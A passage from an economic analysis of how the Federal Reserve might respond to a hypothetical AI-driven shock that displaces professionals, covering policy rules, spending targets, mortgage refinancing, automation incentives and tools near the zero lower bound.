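Austan Goolsbee has also disputed the comparison with Greenspan. He told reporters that the argument in the 1990s was that "maybe we don't have to raise rates yet", and that nobody was proposing rate cuts on the grounds that productivity was growing quickly. MNI's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates* adds that interest rates were also higher then. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) notes that businesses and investors now take a productivity boom for granted, so they are already spending in anticipation of it. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, objected to the timing, and wanted the Fed to fight current inflation instead of relying on the hope of higher productivity later.

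Warsh has not withdrawn his argument. In the July newsletter *My Warsh decoder ring*, Harris pointed out that Warsh kept praising productivity-led growth and had appointed people who agreed with him to his task force. Harris concluded that Warsh still expected productivity to solve the inflation problem. But so far his view has not led to lower rates. In August he said the Fed's main focus should be on prices, and in September he joined a unanimous FOMC vote to raise rates.

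Cook thinks both sides could be right at different times. She said in February that heavy AI investment may have raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, but that the rate could fall once the productivity gains arrive or if well-off people receive a larger share of income. In that case, cutting rates early because of AI would be a mistake, but the same cut might be necessary some years later.

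### Other targets the Fed could follow

A policy rule is one of several ways economists have proposed to respond to both inflation and unemployment. These would lead to very different decisions after the illustrative shock. The next table compares them, using an output gap of −1.4% for those that need one.

| Approach | With inflation at 1.5% | With inflation at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced-approach rule | 0.85% | 3.85% |
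| Strict inflation targeting | 2.25% | 5.25% |
| Reacting to changes in unemployment, after one year | −4.6% | −0.6% |
| Total spending growth of 4% a year | Cut, because spending grows by 2.1% | Hold, because spending grows by 4.1% |
| Letting prices fall by 1% a year | 2.35% | 5.35% |

Under strict inflation targeting, the central bank responds only to inflation. The figures in the table come from the balanced-approach rule without its unemployment term. With inflation at 3.5%, the Fed would raise its rate by more than a percentage point while unemployment rose to 7%. In practice, most central banks with inflation targets allow themselves a few years to return inflation to target, to limit the damage to jobs. Warsh calls the 2% target fixed, but he also speaks of meeting both of the Fed's goals over the medium term.

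**Reacting to changes.** The Federal Reserve also calculates a first-difference rule, which needs no estimate of the neutral rate or the natural unemployment rate:

$$R_t = R_{t-1} + 0.5\,(\pi_t - 2) - (u_t - u_{t-4})$$

Each quarter, the Fed would start from the previous quarter's rate, add half of any inflation above 2%, and subtract the rise in unemployment over the past year. Money and Banking recommends considering rules of this type, because Orphanides found that errors in estimating changes in the output gap were about a tenth as large as errors in estimating its level.

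One weakness of this rule is that it lowers the interest rate when unemployment rises for structural reasons, just as it does when spending falls. In the illustrative shock, unemployment rises by 0.75 points a quarter from 4% to 7% and inflation stays at 3.5%. If the Fed started from today's rate and followed the rule, its policy rate would reach −0.6% by the end of the year and −2.9% six months later. Once unemployment had been stable for a year, the Fed would start raising its rate by 0.75 points a quarter, even if unemployment was still 7%. The Fed would avoid a permanent mistake about the natural rate but make a very large temporary one. It also warns that rules of this kind often make employment and inflation more volatile.

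A version that reacts to output growth would have the opposite problem. In the example where potential output grew by 5% and actual output by 2%, officials who thought 2% was normal would leave rates alone. Money and Banking acknowledges that officials using a difference rule don't need to know the level of potential output, but still have to judge its growth.

**Targeting total spending.** The American economists Scott Sumner and David Beckworth have argued for years that the Fed should keep nominal GDP, which is total spending in dollars (real output multiplied by its price), growing at a steady rate. A target of 4% a year would mean 2% inflation when real output grew by 2%, and 1% inflation when it grew by 3%. Officials wouldn't need to know whether a change came from supply or demand, or to estimate potential output.

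If output would normally grow by 2%, the shortfall would reduce its growth to about 0.6%. With inflation at 3.5%, total spending would grow by 4.1%, and the Fed would leave its rate alone. With inflation at 1.5%, total spending would grow by 2.1%, and the Fed would cut its rate. These decisions are close to those the balanced-approach rule gives when it uses the output gap, but officials could reach them with published figures.

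Sumner and Beckworth want the Fed to target a level of spending that rises along a fixed path, so that the Fed makes up for past misses. This strengthens the response to a slump, because people know that weak spending will lead to faster spending growth later. But the starting date matters a lot. A path drawn from before the pandemic would be far below today's spending after years of high inflation, and the Fed would have to tighten sharply even during the layoffs.

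Supporters also point out that most debts are fixed in dollars, so steady growth in total income helps borrowers as a group repay them. But after this shock, total income could still grow by 4% while the professionals with the largest mortgages lost most of their income.

**Letting prices fall.** If AI raised real growth to 5%, a 4% spending target would mean prices falling by 1% a year. The economist George Selgin thinks the Fed should allow this. His *Less Than Zero* (1997) argued that when goods become cheaper to make, their prices should fall. Workers then gain through lower prices instead of higher pay, and firms' profit margins stay the same because their costs have fallen too. He distinguished this from the deflation of the 1930s, when prices fell because people spent less.

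Historical evidence partly supports him. Claudio Borio, Magdalena Erdem, Andrew Filardo and Boris Hofmann of the BIS studied 38 economies over about 140 years in *The costs of deflations* (2015). They found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, and most of it came from the Great Depression. Growth slowed much more when property prices fell, especially where households and firms had a lot of debt. This is reassuring about cheaper software and legal advice, but much less so about lost income among people with large mortgages, because that could lower house prices.

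Falling prices would also make existing debts harder to repay. After ten years of 2% inflation, a fixed mortgage payment of $3,000 a month costs the borrower about $2,460 in today's money. After ten years of prices falling by 1% a year, it costs about $3,320. A professional whose pay had fallen from $120,000 to $60,000 would have to pay that larger amount. Setting the inflation target at −1% instead of 2% in the balanced-approach rule would also raise the policy rate by 1.5 percentage points at any given inflation rate, so policy would be tighter during the layoffs. Once prices were falling by 1% a year, a real neutral rate of 1.1% would put the normal policy rate at about 0.1%, leaving almost no room to cut in the next recession.

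### When workers have to change jobs

Rules and targets are rough guides. Economists have also worked out which policy would leave people best off in models of a changing economy. *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation* (Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2021), written for the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, does this with a two-sector model. Demand suddenly shifts from one sector, such as travel, to the other, such as home delivery. Employers can raise wages but can't cut them.

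In the model, the central bank chooses total spending, which is equivalent to choosing the interest rate. Spending is 1 before the shock. In a numerical example, everyone in delivery has a job once spending reaches 0.962, but everyone in travel has one only when it reaches 1.041. Between these levels, extra spending puts travel staff back to work and raises prices in delivery. The best level of spending is always in this range but above its bottom, because a little inflation does almost no harm while every lost job reduces output. Inflation should therefore be above target even though unemployment is high.

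The inflation is useful because travel needs to become cheaper relative to delivery, so that some customers come back. Travel firms can't lower their prices while wages are stuck, so delivery prices have to rise instead. Choosing a different price index wouldn't remove the conflict. Guerrieri and colleagues found no simple measure of inflation that the central bank should hold at its target.

They then let workers move between the sectors at a cost. A worker compares the expected real wage in each:

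$$\psi\,(N_B - \bar N_B) = \rho_B\frac{W_B}{P} - \rho_A\frac{W_A}{P}$$

Here $A$ is the shrinking sector and $B$ the growing one. $N_B - \bar N_B$ is the number of workers who move, and ψ measures how costly moving is. ρ is the chance of having a job, $W$ is the wage and $P$ is the price level.

Lower interest rates can both discourage and encourage workers to change sectors. Suppose a travel job pays $100,000 and a worker who stays in travel has a 70% chance of having one, while a delivery job is guaranteed and pays $80,000. The expected gain from moving to delivery is $10,000. If a rate cut raises the chance of having a travel job to 75%, the gain falls to $5,000 and fewer people move. But if the cut also raises delivery pay to $88,000, the gain rises to $13,000 and more people move.

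Whether wages are completely fixed or can rise, too few people move, because those who leave don't take into account that they shorten the queue for the jobs left behind. So the central bank should cut rates further if cuts encourage people to move, as they do when wages can rise, and less if cuts discourage it, as they do when wages are fixed. Wages that can rise seem more realistic. The economists Jonathon Hazell and Bledi Taska, whom Guerrieri and colleagues cite, found that employers raise the pay they advertise when unemployment falls in their state, but don't lower it when unemployment rises.

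The illustrative shock only partly resembles this model. Customers would still want at least as much legal advice and software, but they would buy it from firms that employ fewer people, so extra spending on those services would mostly go to AI suppliers and owners. Inflation would therefore do little to help the shrinking sector by bringing customers back. Rate cuts could still raise pay in growing occupations and attract people to them, but a laid-off lawyer can't become a nurse without years of training. The model therefore supports accepting a little more inflation than usual during the change, but less than it would for travel workers. Guerrieri and colleagues also show that a government subsidy for changing jobs would give the central bank a better combination of inflation and unemployment.

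### When the change comes from automation

Fornaro and Wolf model automation directly and find that it raises inflation at first if the central bank keeps everyone in work. In their simulation, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 57%. If everyone keeps a job at the same wage, total pay stays the same, so its share can fall that far only if national income in dollars rises by about 5.3% (60/57 ≈ 1.053). If automation has raised output by only 1% so far, prices have to rise by more than 4%. Once firms have built enough equipment to raise output by 10%, the simulation's long-run gain, prices could be about 4% lower than at the start.

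The simulation spreads the change over several years, so inflation rises by less than this in any one year. Inflation then falls slightly below target as productivity catches up. If the central bank keeps inflation on target throughout, it has to tighten at the start, and employment falls. A fixed path for total spending has the same drawback, because full employment at unchanged wages would require spending to rise 5.3% above the path.

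This conflicts with Selgin's proposal. Letting prices fall works well when higher productivity makes each worker more valuable. When machines replace workers, the real wage at which firms would employ everyone can fall, and since employers rarely cut pay, real wages usually fall through higher prices. But in the model, every worker can do any job that machines can't. The 5 million professionals would differ a lot in what other work they could do, so higher prices might put few of them back to work while lowering everyone's real pay.

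Lower rates could also speed up automation by making it cheaper to borrow to buy machines. In the model in Fornaro and Wolf (2021), *Monetary policy in the age of automation*, firms automate less when the central bank tightens, which can lower productivity, even permanently. Low rates could raise productivity and wages in the long run. So tight money might protect some jobs for a time but reduce output. Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, argues that this protection results largely from assuming a single typical household that both works and owns the machines.

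Interest rates would probably have little effect on the layoffs themselves. In Fornaro and Wolf's 2026 calibration, capital has to earn 5.5% a year and loses 15% of its value, so using it costs 20.5% of its price each year. A two-point cut in the required return would lower that cost by about a tenth. The company that replaced $1 billion of analysts with $300 million of AI services would then pay about $270 million at best, but it would have automated the work without the cut. A rate cut would change the decision only for tasks where AI and people cost nearly the same.

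### Choosing a number

The FOMC could allow for its uncertainty by weighting the results of the rule. Suppose inflation is 3.5%, and let $p$ be the probability that the natural unemployment rate is still 4.2%. If it isn't, assume that the output gap of −1.4% is right, which means a natural rate of 6.3%. The average is then

$$R = 3.85 - 4.2\,p$$

If officials put the probability at one in four, the rule gives an interest rate of 2.8%, about one percentage point below today's. Each additional ten percentage points of probability lowers the rate by 0.42 percentage points.

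Money and Banking gives reasons to move a little less than this at first. William Brainard showed in the 1960s that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a tool works should use it more cautiously. Orphanides and John Williams, now president of the New York Fed, found that trusting bad estimates of the benchmarks does more harm than distrusting good ones. The usual objection to small steps, that a central bank with its policy rate near zero should cut quickly while it still can, is weak at a rate of nearly 4% but would become stronger with each cut.

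The FOMC would have to stop being cautious once the evidence became clear. If working hours and vacancies fell in industries that AI had hardly touched, officials might raise $p$ to three in four, and the rule's rate would drop to 0.7%. The FOMC would then have to cut by another two points within a few months. Money and Banking advises the committee to tell people in advance that it might do this. Warsh dislikes early guidance about future decisions because he thinks it limits the Fed's freedom to change course. But if lenders hadn't heard that a larger cut was possible, the first point of cuts would lower long-term borrowing costs by less.

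## Checking whether rate cuts reach displaced professionals

A lower policy rate can reach a household by reducing its debt payments, making new borrowing cheaper, raising the value of its house and shares, weakening the dollar, or creating work at employers whose sales rise. Even if rate cuts closed the whole shortfall in spending, they could still fail to reach most of the 5 million displaced professionals, because these routes mostly require a salary, an asset or a skill that employers want.

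A hypothetical household lives on one salary of $150,000 and owes $600,000 on a new 30-year mortgage fixed at 6.5%. It pays $3,792 a month, or 30% of its income before tax, plus property tax and insurance. The worker then loses the job to AI and, after some months on unemployment benefits that don't cover the mortgage, finds a new one at $75,000. The mortgage payment now takes 61% of the household's pre-tax income, and some households in this position would default.

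### A lower mortgage rate that the household can't get

If the Fed cut its policy rate by two percentage points and the rate on this loan fell by as much, to 4.5%, the payment would drop to $3,040 a month, saving about $9,000 a year. That is 12% of the $75,000 in lost pay, or roughly a sixth of the loss after tax.

But the rate on a fixed loan doesn't fall by itself. The household would have to refinance at the market rate, which averaged 7.21% for new 30-year loans in early December, up from 6.19% a year earlier, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). If that rate fell two points to 5.21%, the household would save about $5,900.

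Mortgage rates may also fall by less than the policy rate, because they usually move with the yields on five- to ten-year Treasury bonds, as Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Continue Higher Despite Steady Bond Market* explains. The Fed's policy rate is in the same 3.75–4.00% range as in early December 2025, but mortgage rates have risen by one point since then. In late 2024 the Fed cut by one point in three months, and the average mortgage rate rose from about 6.1% to 7% by mid-January. Even when November's jobs figures came in 96,000 below forecast, they lowered the rate for the best borrowers by only 0.07 points, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data*.

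The table gives the payment on $600,000 over 30 years at each of these rates.

| Mortgage rate | Monthly payment | Saving per year | Share of a $150,000 salary | Share of a $75,000 salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5%, the existing loan | $3,792 | None | 30% | 61% |
| 4.5%, two points below the existing loan | $3,040 | $9,000 | 24% | 49% |
| 5.21%, two points below today's market | $3,298 | $5,900 | 26% | 53% |
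| 6.21%, one point below today's market | $3,679 | $1,400 | 29% | 59% |

In the last case, refinancing would hardly be worthwhile. If fees came to 2% of the loan, or $12,000, the household would need almost nine years to recover them.

The larger obstacle is that lenders want proof of income. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys a large share of American mortgages, generally won't buy a loan if the borrower's debt payments exceed half of gross income. With $800 a month of property tax and insurance, a household earning $75,000 would meet that limit only at a mortgage rate below 2.4%, which is lower than the average 30-year mortgage rate has ever been. While unemployed, the worker would have no salary to document. Before the layoff, the same household would have qualified easily, even at 7.21%.

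So the timing of the cuts matters a lot. Professionals who still had jobs could refinance, and with more cash left each month they might not cut their spending so much out of fear. Most of those who had already lost their jobs would be too late to refinance.

### Who refinanced in past downturns

Anthony DeFusco and John Mondragon studied this obstacle to refinancing in *No Job, No Money, No Refi* (2020). After the financial crisis, the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insures mortgages, changed its rules so that unemployed borrowers could no longer use a simple form of refinancing, and many others had to pay more of the costs upfront. Refinancing dropped sharply, especially among people who were probably out of work or faced the new costs. Unemployed borrowers evidently wanted lower payments, but the paperwork kept them from refinancing.

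Home equity, the value of a house minus the debt on it, can be just as important. *Regional Heterogeneity and the Refinancing Channel of Monetary Policy* (Beraja, Fuster and colleagues, 2018) compares American cities after the Fed announced its first round of QE in November 2008. The dollar value of mortgage lending almost tripled, according to *Regional heterogeneity and monetary policy*, a summary by the think tank Brookings. But refinancing increased more than twice as much in the quarter of cities with the most home equity as in the quarter with the least. Very few people refinanced in places like Las Vegas, where most owners owed more than their homes were worth.

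Homeowners refinanced most in the cities with the lowest unemployment. Owners there took out extra cash comparable to all the unemployment benefits paid in the low-equity cities in 2009, and they bought almost 250,000 additional cars. Rate cuts helped the country as a whole but widened the gap between regions.

In the 2001 recession, refinancing rose most in cities with high unemployment. House prices were still growing, at similar rates in places with many and few job losses. In that respect 2001 is the better guide to a shock that starts with salaries, at least until falling incomes bring down house prices in cities with many professionals. But Beraja and colleagues compared cities rather than households, so within each city, people who kept their jobs may have done most of the refinancing. They also point out that lenders lose the interest that borrowers save. Total spending in their model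 still rises, mainly because refinancing lets people who are short of cash spend some of their home equity.

In 2001 most borrowers could also refinance at a lower rate, but most no longer can. *FHFA’s Q2 National Mortgage Database* (McBride, 2026) reports that 49.1% of outstanding fixed-rate mortgages had rates under 4% in the second quarter of 2026, and 65.6% had rates under 5%. Even if the market rate fell to 5.21%, two-thirds of borrowers would gain nothing by refinancing. Most of those who would gain are among the 22.5% who pay more than 6%. *Rate lock-in holds firm as pandemic-era mortgages set record* (Once, 2026) uses Realtor.com data to show that loans made between mid-2019 and mid-2022 are a record 42.8% of the total. Their share is this high because borrowers have little reason to pay them off.

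A household with a $600,000 loan at 3% pays $2,530 a month. After the move to a $75,000 salary, that would be 40% of its income, which is hard to manage but far better than 61%. Rate cuts would not lower its mortgage payment, although it also needs less help.

Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Wong, in *State Dependent Effects of Monetary Policy*, find that rate cuts have a stronger effect when borrowers could save a lot by refinancing. These potential savings are small at present but growing. Only 7.3% of mortgages had rates above 6% in mid-2022, and Realtor.com projects that the share at 6% or more will reach 27% to 28.5% by mid-2027 if market rates stay above that level. A rate cut would therefore help more people after an AI shock in 2028 than after one in 2027, provided they still had enough income to apply for refinancing.

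### Where mortgage rates float

In Australia most mortgages have variable rates, and British borrowers usually fix theirs for only two to five years. A household with a floating rate would get the two-point reduction without applying or having its salary checked. Calza, Monacelli and Stracca (2013), cited in Auclert's *Monetary Policy and the Redistribution Channel* (2017), found that consumption reacts much more strongly to monetary policy in countries where most mortgages have adjustable rates.

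Some Americans also have adjustable-rate loans, and Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and colleagues (2017) studied what happened when those loans reset to lower rates after the financial crisis. Payments fell by up to half, and car purchases rose by up to 35%. Borrowers also used part of the savings to pay down debt, which limited the rise in spending. Areas with more adjustable-rate loans had fewer defaults and did better on employment.

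These loans would be a burden in a year like 2026, when central banks are raising rates. A quarter-point increase adds about $100 a month to the payment on $600,000. In one version of Auclert's model, where debt is short-term, borrowers at their credit limit save much of the gain from a rate cut but have to reduce spending steeply when rates rise. This could help explain why rate increases have tended to lower output by more than cuts have raised it. The same effect would make a mistaken increase just before the layoffs harmful in any country with floating-rate mortgages.

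### Savings, shares and the dollar

Rate cuts can even make a displaced professional slightly poorer. Auclert measures a household's gain or loss from a rate change by its "unhedged interest rate exposure," which is its income and maturing assets over a given period, minus its spending and the debts it has to repay or renew. After a cut, a household with money left over has to reinvest it at a lower rate, so it loses.

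Take a professional with $110,000 in the bank, typical for the top tenth by income, who expects to use $50,000 of it in the first year without work. The remaining $60,000 earns two points less after the cut, a loss of up to $1,200 a year. The fixed mortgage doesn't enter the calculation because its rate can't change. If the mortgage floated, the whole $600,000 would count as debt up for renewal. The household would then come out $10,800 ahead in the first year, with $12,000 less mortgage interest to set against the $1,200. (Its monthly payments would fall by only $9,000 a year, because at a lower rate more of each payment goes to repaying the loan.)

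Across the whole economy this redistribution increases spending, because people who gain from lower rates tend to have a higher MPC than those who lose. Auclert found this in all three household surveys he used, one Italian and two American. The redistribution raised spending about as much as the ordinary incentive to spend sooner when rates fall, if that incentive is weak (1/σ between 0.1 and 0.2). The earlier calculations set σ to 1, which assumes a much stronger incentive.

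Unexpected inflation also moves wealth from savers to borrowers. If prices rose 1% more than expected, the real value of a $600,000 mortgage would fall by about $6,000. That would help little if the borrower's pay had halved. Auclert estimates that such a rise in prices increases total consumption by no more than 0.1%.

People without a salary mostly can't get new loans, but they can still draw on credit they arranged while they had one. A home equity line of credit lets owners borrow against their house up to a limit, usually at a floating rate, so a two-point cut would save someone who had drawn $100,000 $2,000 a year in interest. Lenders can freeze these lines if the borrower's finances get much worse, and many froze them in 2008 when house prices fell.

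Rate cuts that raise share prices would help people who own a lot of shares. Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner estimated in 2005 that an unexpected quarter-point cut raised American share prices by about 1%. An unexpected full-point cut might then add 4%, or $2.4 trillion, to a stock market worth $60 trillion. If shareholders spent an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar gained, their spending would rise by about $70 billion a year, a quarter of the $288 billion by which displaced households had cut back. A displaced professional with $200,000 in a retirement account would gain $8,000 on paper, but anyone under 59½ would usually owe income tax and a 10% penalty on withdrawals.

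A lower dollar makes American goods and services cheaper abroad, which supports jobs in factories, farming and tourism. It also helps law firms, consultancies and software companies that sell to foreigners, although they could meet the extra orders with AI instead of hiring. The first effect on the household is higher prices. A common estimate is that a 10% fall in the dollar raises US consumer prices by about half a percent.

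### Why most of the effect depends on jobs

In the standard spending equation, a rate cut works by making people want to spend sooner. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (short for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian"), replaced the equation's single typical household with many households that differ in income and in how much of their wealth they can easily spend. They simulated a surprise cut of one percentage point that mostly faded within a year. Only 19% of the rise in consumption over that year came directly from the lower interest rate. Higher pay contributed 51% and government transfers 32%, while changes in returns on shares and other long-term assets subtracted 2%.

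In the main version of the model, the government immediately passes its savings on interest to households as transfers. Congress might instead use the money to borrow less, and that third of the effect would then arrive late or not at all.

In the model, households with no easily accessible money do about 20% of the spending, and their spending responds three times as strongly to a rate cut as other households' does. They therefore account for more than 40% of the total response, and almost all of their part comes from their income rising. A professional who has a large mortgage and has spent the severance pay is now in this group, and would spend nearly all of any new income.

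But the model has no unemployment, so when firms need more labour, everyone's pay can rise. A laid-off analyst gains nothing from other people's longer hours or higher wages until an employer makes an offer. If firms met a third of the extra demand with AI instead of staff, the part of the rate cut's effect that comes from pay would shrink by about a third, and the total effect by about a sixth, before any knock-on effects.

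More of the gain may go to shareholders as well. In one version of the model in *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK* (Alves, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), firms find it costly to adjust their capital quickly. Total consumption responds as much as it does without that cost, but more of the response comes through share prices and less through pay. Companies waiting for chips and power connections face a similar limit, so lower rates raise the value of the data centres they already have.

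Hiring is already weak. Employers hired 5.4 million people in October, or 3.4% of employment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The rate was about the same in 2013, when unemployment was above 7% for most of the year. Job openings reached their highest level since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). That is good evidence that no white-collar collapse has begun, but weaker evidence of how quickly a displaced person would find work, because openings rose while hiring did not.

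By the earlier estimate, closing the spending shortfall would save about 1.2 million jobs. After the illustrative shock, the 5 million displaced professionals would make up 42% of the unemployed. If they got 42% of the 1.2 million jobs, about 500,000 of them, or one in ten, would be back at work. The true number would probably be lower, because many of those jobs would be ones that waiters and shop staff kept as a result of the rate cut.

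Past rate cuts have mainly helped people with low earnings. Chang and Schorfheide, in *On the Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks on Earnings and Consumption Heterogeneity*, find that cuts narrow earnings gaps by lifting people at the bottom out of unemployment, but widen consumption gaps. An unemployed professional is also at the bottom of the earnings distribution, but the jobs that return when spending recovers are usually different from the one they lost.

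### Construction and factory jobs

In the simulation by Kaplan and colleagues, investment rose about three times as much as consumption. Sales of houses, cars, appliances and machinery respond most to interest rates because buyers use credit and can delay the purchase. Higher rates have already hurt house sales, with signed contracts falling 7.3% in September alone, according to Once's article in *Mortgage Professional*. Lower rates would bring some buyers back, and builders and furniture makers would hire.

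Construction and manufacturing together employ about 21 million Americans, fewer than the 30 million people in the exposed professional occupations. If rate cuts raised employment in both sectors by 3%, which would be a strong response, they would add around 600,000 jobs. Many of those jobs would require skills that an accountant doesn't have, and an apprentice electrician usually trains for four or five years. A displaced professional could work as an estimator, purchasing manager or bookkeeper in these sectors without retraining, but AI can do much of that work too, and many other laid-off professionals would apply.

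Mortgage lending used to be the rate-sensitive work that office staff could move into most easily. In past refinancing booms, lenders hired thousands of loan officers and processors, many with no background in banking. Checking documents and assembling files are now among the easier tasks to automate, so a refinancing boom during an AI shock might create far fewer of these jobs.

Restaurants and hotels would hire more readily, because they need people and training is short. They pay about $30,000 a year on average, partly because many shifts are short, which is less than the household's mortgage payments of $45,500 a year. The $75,000 job in the example is therefore a fairly good outcome. Someone who took a restaurant job would count as employed, which would lower the unemployment rate, but the household would still cut back sharply and could lose its home.

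### Whether cheaper money would speed up the layoffs

The same rate cuts would lower the cost of building and buying the AI systems that replace people. Lane argues that tighter financial conditions would hurt both the sectors that produce AI and those that use it, so looser conditions should help them. He doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

A two-point fall in the return that investors require lowers the yearly cost of using machines by about a tenth, as the Fornaro and Wolf figures implied. If chips and buildings make up half the price of an AI service, the service becomes 5% cheaper. Suppose the tasks AI can do are spread evenly by cost, from those where it is almost free to those where it costs more than staff. By this rough estimate, the lower price would make it worthwhile to replace about 5% more people, or roughly 260,000 on top of the 5 million, which is about a fifth of the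 1.2 million jobs that the cuts would save.

Assuming an even spread probably exaggerates the effect. If most layoffs are like those at the company with $1 billion of analysts, where AI was so much cheaper that interest rates made no difference, far fewer are close to the margin.

The recent boom in AI investment also suggests that interest rates have only a minor influence on it. Lenzu reports that capital spending by five of the largest AI infrastructure companies grew more than 65% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, compared with 9% at other large US companies. The Fed held its policy rate above 4% for most of that time. Companies were spending because they expected large returns from AI.

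These companies may become more sensitive to interest rates as they borrow more. Their spending has begun to exceed the cash their businesses bring in, and Lenzu cites projections that they will need about $1.5 trillion of outside funding over three years. If all of it were debt, a rate two percentage points lower would save them $30 billion a year, less than 5% of the $650 billion that Citadel Securities estimates for annual AI investment.

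Cheaper credit would also go first to firms well placed to automate. Ottonello and Winberry's *Financial Heterogeneity and the Investment Channel of Monetary Policy* finds that companies with little debt and low default risk respond most to changes in monetary policy. Lenzu notes that AI adoption is more common at larger firms, which can more easily pay for the data, skills and reorganisation it needs. These groups overlap, though a large company with plenty of cash may not need a rate cut to buy AI services.

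The evidence is better on what firms do when equipment becomes cheaper, though it comes from factories. Since 2001, US tax rules known as bonus depreciation have let companies deduct the cost of new equipment sooner, which works much like cheaper finance. Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett and colleagues (2021) compared manufacturing plants that benefited more from these rules with plants that benefited less. The first group invested more and employed more people, mainly production workers, because lower costs let them expand and the new machines needed operators. Lower rates would add jobs if office automation worked the same way, but AI that drafts contracts may need far fewer operators than a machine tool, and a law firm can expand only if clients want more legal work.

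High interest rates might not slow automation either, because weak sales also push firms to reorganise. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) studied online job advertisements before and after the 2007–2009 recession. In the cities it hit hardest, employers raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, kept them higher until at least 2015, and invested more in equipment. This fits a pattern in which firms replace routine work during a slump and don't bring it back. If the Fed refused to cut rates for fear of financing automation, the economy could lose the 1.2 million jobs that cuts would save, and employers could still replace more of their staff.

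## Acting when the policy rate is near zero

If officials decided that most of the unemployment came from weak spending, they might run out of ordinary rate cuts. They could lower the federal funds range by 3.75 points, from 3.75–4.00% to 0–0.25%, the lowest the Fed has ever set. By mid-December they will probably have 4 points to cut, because nearly all Fed officials expected a quarter-point rise at that month's meeting, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026).

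### How that compares with past cuts

| Easing cycle | Policy rate at the start | Policy rate at the end | Total cut (points) | Rise in unemployment, low to peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | About 19% | About 9% | About 10 | 3.6 |
| 1989–92 | 9.75% | 3% | 6.75 | 2.6 |
| 2001–03 | 6.5% | 1% | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 2007–08 | 5.25% | 0–0.25% | About 5 | 5.6 |
| 2019–20 | 2.25–2.5% | 0–0.25% | 2.25 | 11.3 |

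The common claim that the Fed cuts rates by about five percentage points in a recession holds for 2001 and 2007, but the cuts were larger in the two earlier cycles. Much of the cut in the early 1980s only followed inflation down. In 2020 the Fed had little room to cut and reached zero in March, so the response relied on bond purchases and very large government payments instead.

The illustrative shock raises unemployment by 3 points, about as much as in the recessions that required the Fed to cut its policy rate by five to ten points. Reaching the lowest rate the balanced-approach rule gives, −3.35%, would require a cut of about 7.2 points, nearly twice as much as the Fed can cut before reaching zero. When the output gap is the measure of slack, the rule gives 0.85% and the Fed never reaches zero.

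A large enough fall in spending would have the same effect even if nobody disputed the natural unemployment rate. The layoffs would take 1.4% off GDP, extra saving by worried professionals 0.7%, and a halving of AI investment 0.8%. If share prices also fell by 38%, as in Citrini Research's memo, households would cut spending by $700 billion, which would take another 3.3% off GDP after the multiplier. Together these would make the output gap −6.2%. The rule would then give a policy rate of about −4% with inflation at 1.5%, or about −1% with inflation at 3.5%.

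A policy rate of zero also stimulates the economy more when people expect higher inflation, because the real rate is −3.5% if they expect 3.5% inflation and −1.5% if they expect 1.5%. The Fed would therefore have more room to respond to layoffs in 2027, with inflation still high, than to the same layoffs some years later, after AI had made many things cheaper.

### Promises about future rates

Forward guidance works by lowering long-term rates. If investors expect the policy rate to be zero for two years and 3% for the next eight, the rate on a ten-year loan should be about 2.4%, before any extra charge for risk. If the FOMC convinces them that it will keep the policy rate at zero for four years, the ten-year rate drops to 1.8%.

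Investors may doubt a promise to keep rates low, because they know the FOMC will be tempted to raise them once the economy has recovered. A forecast of low rates without a promise can backfire, because people may take it as a sign that officials expect a long slump. In August 2011 the FOMC said it expected to keep rates exceptionally low at least until mid-2013, and the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.2 percentage points that day. Markets were in turmoil that week, so the announcement may not explain the whole fall.

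In the standard spending equation, a promise to cut rates in five years raises spending today as much as an equal cut now. Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson showed in *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited* (2016) that this result depends on assuming that people can insure themselves against losing their income. In their model, people who can't do so hold on to their savings as protection, and distant promises have much less effect. Professionals waiting to hear whether AI will replace them face this kind of uninsured risk.

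The Fed would also need to choose the conditions attached to a promise carefully. In December 2012 the FOMC said it would keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that it expected inflation of no more than 2.5%. If AI had raised the natural unemployment rate to 6.3%, a promise to keep rates near zero until unemployment fell to 5% would commit the Fed to overheating the economy, unless the promise included a limit on inflation like the one in 2012. Hours and vacancies outside the occupations exposed to AI would be a better condition than unemployment.

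### Buying bonds

In quantitative easing (QE), the Fed buys long-term Treasury bonds and mortgage bonds and pays for them by creating reserves. The sellers tend to buy similar assets, which raises the prices of other long-term bonds and lowers their yields. The Fed's purchases mainly reduce the term premium, the extra yield that investors want for tying up money for years. They can also signal that officials don't intend to raise rates soon.

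Joseph Gagnon, Matthew Raskin and colleagues added up market movements around the announcements of the first QE programme, which began in late 2008. Ten-year Treasury yields fell by 0.91 percentage points and yields on mortgage bonds by 1.13 points. Markets were barely functioning at the time, so this is probably close to the most QE can do. John Williams reviewed a wider set of studies in 2014 and estimated that $600 billion of purchases lowers the ten-year yield by 0.15 to 0.25 points, about as much as a policy-rate cut of 0.75 to 1 point would.

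The economy has roughly doubled since then, so the same effect would now take about $1.2 trillion. Replacing three points of cuts would take $3.6 trillion to $4.8 trillion. The Fed's holdings are already about $6.8 trillion, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026), and peaked at about $9 trillion in 2022. Buying that much would raise them to between $10.4 trillion and $11.6 trillion.

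### Bernanke's three points

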